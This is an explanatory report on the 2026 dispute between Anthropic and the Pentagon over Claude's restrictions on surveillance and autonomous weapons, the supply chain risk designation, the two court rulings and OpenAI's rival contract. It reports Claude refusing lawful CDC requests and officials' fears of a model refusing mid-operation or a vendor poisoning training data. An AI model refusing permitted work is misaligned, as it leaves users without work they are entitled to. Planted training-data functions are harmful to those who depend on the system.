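The two sides began to disagree in the autumn of 2025, while discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". From early December, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Lin described their private negotiations as consistently respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it decided Anthropic was the wrong choice.

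Hegseth made the Pentagon's position a general rule on 9 January. In that day's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

The rest of the strategy helps explain why a supplier's restrictions bothered Hegseth, who was trying to waive his own department's rules. He described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does something its makers and users did not intend. He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a monthly board with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute.

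The instruction applied to all suppliers without naming any. It came seven weeks before Anthropic publicly refused to accept it, but Michael and Amodei had already been arguing for at least a month. Anthropic's private resistance may therefore have helped prompt the instruction.

### The two restrictions and the reasons for them

Anthropic explained the restrictions most fully on 26 February, in Amodei's (2026) *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The first restriction was on "mass domestic surveillance", which he called "incompatible with democratic values". As an example, he wrote that the government could buy personal records without a warrant and use AI to assemble them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". He argued that where such surveillance was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up with the technology.

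The second restriction covered "fully autonomous weapons", which Amodei defined as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He thought they might prove critical for national defence, but considered today's most advanced models "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also argued that such weapons need proper oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but according to Amodei, the Pentagon had not accepted.

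More reliable models would remove much of Amodei's case against autonomous weapons, but more capable models would strengthen his objection to mass surveillance by making such surveillance easier. In the private emails, he also raised a practical concern about surveillance, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models could reduce that problem, but the objection based on rights would remain.

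Both restrictions were narrow, and Anthropic supported a lot of military work that many of Google's protesters in 2018 would have refused:

| Use of Claude | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| Lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence | Supported |
| Offensive cyber operations | Permitted |
| Planning and simulating military operations | Permitted |
| Helping to choose targets while a person makes the decision | Permitted |
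| Partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine | Supported as "vital to the defense of democracy" |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Refused for now |
| Profiling Americans in bulk, even from data bought legally | Refused |

The surveillance restriction gave no protection to people outside the United States.

### Venezuela, Iran and the Minab school

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios reported in February that the military had used Claude in the operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. The court record doesn't show whether the executive who asked was worried about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. But Amodei told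 the Pentagon before Trump's order that Anthropic didn't object to this use of Claude, and the government doesn't dispute this.

The United States went to war with Iran within about a day of that order, while Claude was still running on Pentagon systems. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported the military's assurance that humans made the final decisions. If that is accurate, the fighting stayed within Anthropic's restriction on weapons. Anthropic did not try to withdraw Claude during the war. On 5 March, Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, until it had moved to other suppliers.

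The hardest case for Anthropic was a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Amnesty International called it an unlawful US attack and counted 156 dead, 120 of them children. Human Rights Watch wanted it investigated as a war crime. In June, Bloomberg interviewed Amodei about Claude's reported role in US targeting systems. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such use would not have violated the company's red lines.

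His answer is consistent with the wording of the restrictions. Anthropic's limit on weapons requires a person to decide whether to attack, but sets no standard for that decision. An officer who approves a bad target from a list that Claude helped compile still meets the requirement. Anthropic could reasonably reply that the laws of war already cover such mistakes and that no supplier can supervise every strike. Still, anyone who took the red lines for a general safeguard against harm to civilians had misread them.

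### Why the Pentagon refused the restrictions

Officials objected to any company limiting the military. They later also argued that Anthropic might interfere with its own product.

The first objection was about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In early February Michael told reporters that a company cannot sell AI to the Pentagon and then refuse to let it "do Department of War things". Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, argued that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions, and distinguished setting general limits on its product from approving particular operations.

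Officials also called the restrictions unnecessary. In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or for weapons that operate without human involvement, as Fox News reported. If so, the two restrictions would seem not to have prevented anything the Pentagon wanted to do. But Parnell's assurance covered only surveillance he considered illegal, so it did not address Amodei's worry about the purchase and analysis of data that the law arguably allows. In a brief supporting the company, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, stressed how much data the department and other agencies already collect (ACLU and CDT 2026).

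A vague limit can also hinder a customer who never means to cross it. A commander who isn't sure whether a search counts as "mass" surveillance might delay or abandon a legitimate operation. Anthropic had offered some flexibility, but Michael thought this made matters worse. He testified that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to a red line. No military would want to depend on such a call during a battle. Anthropic denied wanting such a role and said it had proposed contract language disclaiming one.

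Michael made the argument about interference later, in a four-page memorandum of 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decision. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, or "subtly poison the training data" to add unwanted functions. He described the risk as rising in steps: Anthropic first insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for an "approval role" in operations, then turned "increasingly hostile" in the press, and finally its leaders questioned how the military was using Claude. He wrote that the question to Palantir "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

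Some of this fear had little technical basis. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that an installed model is static and that Anthropic cannot access it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before approving it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that by August the government had largely backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access installed models, and had conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than comparable AI models.

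The government then emphasised future versions, arguing that Anthropic could secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into a model before delivery. This worry is harder to dismiss, because Hegseth wanted frequent updates, Anthropic trains every new version, and testing cannot reveal everything a model might do. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Nobody suggested that this was malicious, but it showed how a model's built-in limits can obstruct an agency's lawful work. Since the same worry applies to every company that trains a model, the case against Anthropic depended on whether officials trusted it.

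### The meeting of 24 February and the Defense Production Act

Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He did not describe Claude as unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other federal agency.

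Hegseth also threatened that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The act lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before any others. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime. In 2020 Trump used the act to make General Motors produce ventilators. The act works best when a company already sells what the government wants and the government only needs its order filled first.

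Anthropic and the Pentagon were disputing contract terms, not a delay in supplying Claude. The regulations for priority orders generally let a supplier reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, but it is unsettled whether a ban on surveillance counts as one of those terms. An order to remove the restrictions from the contract would at least have concerned an existing product. If the government had ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer declined certain tasks, the company would have had to make something new, which is a much bigger demand to base on a law about priorities.

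Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one labelled Anthropic a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. The threats make more sense as negotiating pressure than as security measures. Even if the Pentagon believed that Claude was valuable and Anthropic unreliable, forcing Anthropic to supply a military model would be an odd way to protect the military from sabotage. Trump and Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic and did not force it to supply Claude.

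Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He acknowledged the department's right to choose suppliers who shared its views, and said Anthropic would prefer to keep serving it with the two restrictions in place.

### From the president's order to the end of use

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump announced on Truth Social, his social media platform, that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth took to X to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

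Taken literally, that part of Hegseth's post would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government's lawyer told the court on 24 March that it had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and, when asked why Hegseth had written it, said "I don't know". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) records these exchanges.

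Civilian agencies obeyed Trump within days. The General Services Administration removed Claude from its AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it. Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs also dropped or suspended it. The agency responsible for US nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. None of these agencies had been negotiating with Anthropic over autonomous weapons.

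Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Anthropic received two letters citing different laws, and it challenged both in court on 9 March. Michael had called the company an unacceptable threat to national security on 2 March, but on 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon may still have been willing to sign a deal Anthropic could accept, but the two sides never concluded one.

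The department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from all department systems within 180 days. Lin dates the order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny, summarising a later appeals ruling, dates it to 6 March, so the deadline was 1 or 2 September. By April the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred its other contractors from subcontracting to the company, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Lin had blocked the government's measures in March, but she did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from choosing another supplier.

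Removing Claude took longer than planned. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In early September Michael said that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven Smart System. 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a Korean account of the BBC report, attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. It put the delay at about two months past an end-of-August target, but the BBC report's date suggests little more than one.

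### What the refusal cost Anthropic, and what it gained

The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic expected to earn much more from government work. Before 2026 it had projected several hundred million dollars a year in recurring public-sector revenue, and that revenue then grew fourfold between December and the end of January. It expected the business to reach billions of dollars within five years.

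Anthropic also lost business from customers who had nothing to do with the two restrictions. More than 100 businesses told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. Deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars stalled, and some customers ended their contracts. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic warned that, if the measures stood in full, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and that its total 2026 revenue could fall by several billion dollars.

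Anthropic's executives gave these figures in a lawsuit in which the company needed to prove harm, so the figures are probably on the high side. Meanwhile, Amodei was reassuring customers, writing on 5 March that the designation could not affect the "vast majority" of them because it applied only to work done directly under Pentagon contracts. Both claims can be true, since the legal effect was narrow but a nervous company might still drop Claude rather than pay lawyers to work out where the limit lay.

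1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., also abandoned a planned investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic was still saying in September that the designation had cost it billions in lost business and hurt its reputation ahead of a planned stock-market listing. By then, Lin's rulings had blocked the government's broadest measures, which probably limited the losses.

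The refusal also earned Anthropic support. Trade associations of government contractors filed a brief describing the harm to their members, and 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the punishment would discourage open debate about AI's dangers. Civil-liberties groups also supported Anthropic in court. This goodwill may have helped the company recruit staff and win customers, but its business was growing fast for other reasons, and nobody has published a convincing estimate of how much the refusal contributed. Amodei lost some of this goodwill through a message to staff on the day of Trump's order, in which he accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of "straight up lies" about their new agreement. He apologised for its tone after it leaked.

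Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government recovered quickly. In April, senior White House officials held talks with Amodei about Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. Both sides had reason to want the government to use it. According to news reports cited by Lin, NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was apparently adopting a new Anthropic model while the others were removing an older one.

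### What changed at the Pentagon

The Pentagon kept its policy when it changed suppliers. It adopted neither restriction as a department-wide rule and continued to use large language models for intelligence and military planning. Parnell's assurances amount to a public pledge, which the department can withdraw as easily as a company can withdraw its own.

The dispute probably affected the government's rules on suppliers. In his June memorandum, Trump demanded protection against interference by suppliers. This demand closely follows Michael's complaints about Anthropic, including his fear that a supplier could disable the military's AI, and it moved policy in the opposite direction from what Anthropic wanted. The slow removal of Claude also illustrated the dependence on single vendors that Trump criticized in the memorandum, though the government would have diversified to some extent anyway,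 since the Pentagon had signed agreements with four AI companies in July 2025.

Anthropic's refusal put some pressure on the Pentagon's supply of AI models. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, during a war, and some of its officials were still trying to reach an agreement in March. This suggests that a supplier whose product is already built into many systems has more bargaining power than Google had in 2018. The advantage was temporary because three competitors had comparable models and the Pentagon was willing to accept the inconvenience of switching.

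## What the courts decided about punishing or excluding a company that refuses

On 9 March 2026 Anthropic sued the Pentagon in San Francisco and in Washington. A San Francisco judge ruled in August that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. Four weeks later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. Neither case concerned the rules on autonomous weapons or surveillance.

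### Two exclusion powers and two courts

Hegseth used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. Congress created the older power, now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, because it feared that the global trade in information technology left military systems open to attack. The newer one comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which civilian agencies can use too. The two powers differ in ways that later mattered, as the August order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explain:

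| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and a chance to respond before the exclusion, or as soon as practicable afterwards if the need is urgent |
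| What the agency may do | Keep the supplier's products out of sensitive military systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Refuse contracts with the supplier and bar contractors from using it in their work for the agency |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under both statutes, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 3252 also requires a notice to Congress that discusses the alternatives.

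Under the 2018 act, only the D.C. Circuit can hear such cases, so Anthropic had to split its challenge. In San Francisco it contested the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to all agencies, and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company. Section 3252 offered little support for the order or the ban. Lawfare pointed out that the section covers only Pentagon purchases, so it could not justify a ban at the Treasury. The government did not try to defend the ban on contractors.

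### The temporary order of March

The San Francisco complaint's five counts alleged retaliation for protected views, a lack of fair procedure and breaches of the laws that govern federal agencies (Beck, 2026, *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Such an order preserves the existing position until the court decides the case, and a plaintiff normally gets one only by showing that it is likely to win and would suffer lasting harm in the meantime.

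Lin's order restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, before Trump's post. On 2 April the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, but it did not ask for an emergency suspension of the order, even though it had called the company an unacceptable threat. Both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

### Testing for retaliation

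On 27 August Lin decided most of the case for Anthropic without a trial, because the two sides agreed on the facts that mattered. Her central finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to punish a person or company for protected speech. To prove retaliation, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

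Anthropic could point to several public statements by Amodei as speech: a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, an interview with The New York Times in February, and the refusal he published afterwards. The government's lawyers replied that a contract negotiation is not speech. Lin rejected this argument, relying on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Janus* (2018), the court treated bargaining between a public-sector union and a state as speech of great public concern. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), it held that officials are not exempt from the First Amendment just because they target an organisation's business relationships.

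The government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary speaker, and trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

To assess motive, Lin looked at what officials had written and when. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Emil Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties on social media the day after Amodei's statement, before officials had begun the formal process. Lin thought this made little sense except as an attempt to make a public example of a critic.

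Some of this evidence is more ambiguous than Lin allowed. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin read this as a complaint about public pressure, since the private talks had been polite. But Trump said immediately afterwards that Anthropic wanted to make the department "obey their Terms of Service", which fits the government's account that it objected to the contract terms at least as well as it fits Lin's reading.

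The government then had to prove that it would have imposed the same measures if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Its lawyers argued that officials had tolerated Amodei's views for years and acted only when he rejected the contract term. Lin answered that the Pentagon had also accepted the two restrictions for years, and had recorded no supply chain concern until the press reported the dispute. She also cited Michael's attempt to close a deal the day after the designation, and thought the Pentagon might well have signed quietly after publicly punishing the company.

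The government also asked for a more lenient test from *Pickering*, a 1968 case about a public school board. Under that test, when the government acts as an employer or a customer, courts weigh the speaker's rights against the government's need to run its own operations. Lin held that the test did not apply because Trump and Hegseth had done more than end a contract, as an unhappy customer would. They had tried to cut Anthropic off from every agency and every military contractor. She added that the government would have lost under this test too, since a ban at agencies with no role in national security went far beyond what any risk of sabotage could justify.

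At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. Lin cited this as a sign of where the government's argument could lead.

### The other faults Lin found

The section 3252 designation would have failed even without a retaliatory motive. Michael had argued that Anthropic met the legal definition of a supply chain risk because its terms gave it an "operational veto". Lin read the definition as covering covert acts by an adversary, such as hiding malicious code. A supplier that argues openly about its contract doesn't fit that definition, even if it refuses to compromise.

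Officials had also skipped required steps. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters, none of which discussed a less intrusive measure. Under the Pentagon's own rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk. Michael did it instead, while negotiating the contract, and finished one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the fair procedure that the Fifth Amendment guarantees. Officials must tell a domestic company what they suspect and hear its reply before they label it a danger, unless the matter is truly urgent. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on its list of Chinese military companies. At a hearing, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's belief that it could interfere with an installed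 model.

Lin struck down the designation, blocked both the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors, and refused to delay her order by even a week. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also rejected some or all of the claims against a few agencies because they had done little or nothing to carry out Trump's order.

Reactions on the right were divided. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, saw the case as a warning to officials who make flimsy security allegations and attack businesses on social media. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That objection has some force against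 Lin's reading of section 3252, but it does not justify banning Claude at the Treasury.

### The D.C. Circuit's wartime caution

In the Washington case, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. It pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding its contractors to do so. A three-judge panel refused on 8 April but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

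At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon then finished reconsidering its decision, the exclusion stayed in place, and the court combined Anthropic's second petition with its first.

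### Katsas's opinion for the majority

On 25 September Katsas, joined by Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He began with how Anthropic makes Claude. The company blocks some tasks outright, such as helping to build biological weapons, and trains Claude on a written "constitution" of principles, which include respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei had described the result as an "identity, character, values, and personality".

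Katsas thought these methods meant Claude might decline a task its military users needed done. He noted that built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

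This reasoning avoids the technical mistake that Lin had found in Michael's memorandum. An installed model can refuse a request even if Anthropic has no access to it, because its training may already have made a refusal likely. But the evidence was weaker than the reasoning. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the commercial Claude, which has more restrictions than the version for national security customers, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation. A court that defers heavily to a defence secretary in wartime can accept such evidence, but a judge who wanted proof of a likely failure would probably want more.

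In its summary, the majority found that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly notifying Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons, then giving it a fair chance to object. Anthropic (2026) told the court in its brief that it had received notice on 4 March but the full written determination only on 19 March. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

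### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, whom George H. W. Bush appointed, dissented over the act's definition of a supply chain risk. In May, according to Law & Crime, she had told the lawyers that "for the life of me" she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness", and that words such as "sabotage" require a bad actor.

The disagreement is largely about the phrase "or otherwise manipulate". Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Here those items include sabotage and malicious functions, which supports Henderson. But the list also includes extracting data, which people can do without malice, and Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary". Both points support the majority. The majority's reading is possible, but it extends a law against tampering to a product whose maker has openly designed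 it to refuse some tasks.

### Briefs from outsiders

Outsiders filed fifteen friend-of-the-court briefs for Anthropic and one, written by Thayer, for the government, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, retired military officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, Catholic theologians and the Freedom Economy Business Association. They also included the ACLU and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, which are rarely on the same side.

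The outside groups that supported the company had different reasons. EFF, which joined a brief with other free-speech groups, called the sanctions clear retaliation for a public refusal and a signal that companies must do what the government wants. Trade associations were more worried about contractors who had built Claude into their products and now had to remove it. The nearly unanimous outside support did not persuade the majority, and there is no reason it should have, since companies with government contracts have an obvious interest in limiting the government's power to exclude them.

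### How both rulings can stand

The two courts examined different measures under different laws, so Lin could find that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under section 3252 while Katsas found that it was a "person" whose product created a risk under the 2018 act. Neither court has authority over the other. The Pentagon needs only one valid power to exclude a supplier, so losing under section 3252 did not force it to take Claude back.

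| Measure | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Blocked by Lin |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Blocked by Lin |
| Designation under section 3252 | Struck down by Lin |
| Designation under the 2018 act | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit and in force |

The surviving designation lets the Pentagon refuse to buy Claude and stops contractors from using it on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explained in April. Contractors may still use Claude for unrelated work, and civilian agencies may buy it.

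The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Hegseth made both designations on the same day and in the same dispute, yet Lin found he was punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found he was responding to a refusal. This is partly because the courts considered different speech. Katsas mentioned Anthropic's support for regulation in his summary, whereas Lin focused on the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's demands. She was also reviewing Trump's order and Hegseth's post, which contain most of the insults.

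Both cases may continue. The government was expected to fight Lin's August ruling, according to the Associated Press report *Judge* (Huamani, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the Washington case. It argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also objected that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice the act requires. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, was among those who backed the request.

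The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and federal appeals courts rarely grant such petitions.

### What a company that refuses can rely on

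No company can make the government keep buying on its terms. Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company that refuses can also lose the business of military contractors who would have used its product in their Pentagon work. The company may get no warning first if the secretary declares the matter urgent.

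Public criticism has better protection, but mainly against penalties that go beyond the contract. If Lin's ruling survives, officials cannot lawfully punish a critic by driving it out of unrelated markets or telling other companies not to do business with it. But other judges don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling, and a more careful administration could avoid much of what she relied on. It could use the 2018 act, write down the contract term it needs, consult the right officials and keep its opinion of the company off social media. A court would then have far less evidence of a retaliatory motive, even if the motive were the same.

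A company that refused privately could still be excluded, because the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on the basis of the refusal itself. The company would also have more trouble proving retaliation, since much of Lin's evidence consisted of officials' angry reactions to publicity.

The majority's use of Claude's training could affect even companies with no red lines, because every major developer trains its models to decline some requests. Katsas supported his finding with Anthropic's accounts of how it builds values into Claude. Other developers publish similar accounts, which a future defence secretary could cite against them after an unrelated dispute.

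## How rival AI companies responded to the Pentagon

Even if a court limits how the government punishes a company for refusing, it can't stop a competitor from taking the work. On 27 February 2026, the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. By the end of April, xAI and Google also had agreements for classified work.

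### OpenAI's route to a classified contract

In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a narrower rule against using its services to harm people or develop weapons. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril on defences against drones. OpenAI had given up its broadest refusal two years before Hegseth told suppliers to accept "any lawful use".

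OpenAI stayed out of classified systems for longer than Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says this was because its safeguards had not been ready. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, thought OpenAI had been happy to leave the burden to Anthropic.

OpenAI listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. Anthropic had fought over only the first two. OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's.

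The contract wording it published is less strict than the red lines. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had rejected. The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The Pentagon also may not use it for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of existing laws and directives.

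On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording on surveillance. The table compares both versions with Anthropic's restrictions.

| Use of the model | Anthropic's restrictions | OpenAI's wording of February | After the March amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting targets to an officer who decides | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Running a weapon that picks and attacks its own targets | Refused | Permitted unless a rule requires human control | Unchanged |
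| Profiling Americans in bulk from data bought legally | Refused | Arguably permitted | Prohibited if deliberate |
| Foreign intelligence work at the National Security Agency | Permitted | Permitted within existing law | Requires a new agreement |
| Automated decisions with serious consequences | Outside both restrictions | Prohibited where existing rules require a person's approval | Unchanged |

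### Does a reference to existing law add anything?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the Pentagon "agrees with these principles, reflects them in law and policy", as quoted by the website TechYes. Critics replied that a promise to follow the law protects nobody, because the Pentagon has to follow the law anyway.

The critics are right about the wording of the weapons clause. It applies only where a rule requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 contains no such general rule. A commander can satisfy the directive's standard of human judgment before launching a weapon. A weapon that had passed the Pentagon's senior review could run on an OpenAI model without breaching the clause.

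OpenAI said current standards would continue to apply even if the Pentagon later loosened its rules, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date, which could include a later policy. The missing date matters because Trump ordered an update of the directive in June.

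OpenAI's better argument is that it keeps technical control of its models. It says it runs them in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over the software that filters requests, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude or change a model once it was installed. If OpenAI's description is accurate, it has a much better chance than Anthropic had of noticing a forbidden use.

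The company also argued that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. This is true of a drone that must keep working when the enemy jams its radio, but the argument is less convincing for a system in which a model in a data centre chooses the targets and sends coordinates to the drone.

The contract language that OpenAI published does not give the company a right to block lawful uses. In a June memorandum, Trump told agencies to make sure that no supplier can block a system they depend on. OpenAI can end the contract if the government violates its terms, but a lawful use that the terms allow would not violate them.

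### The amendment of 2 March

The surveillance clause changed more than the weapons clause. The new text bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement.

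On 26 February, Amodei used bought data as his example of why existing law was not enough. Four days later, the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limit on such data. OpenAI's post names Anthropic and responds to its arguments. The timing, the subject and OpenAI's explanation all suggest that Anthropic's public refusal helped produce this term. Public criticism of OpenAI's first version probably helped too.

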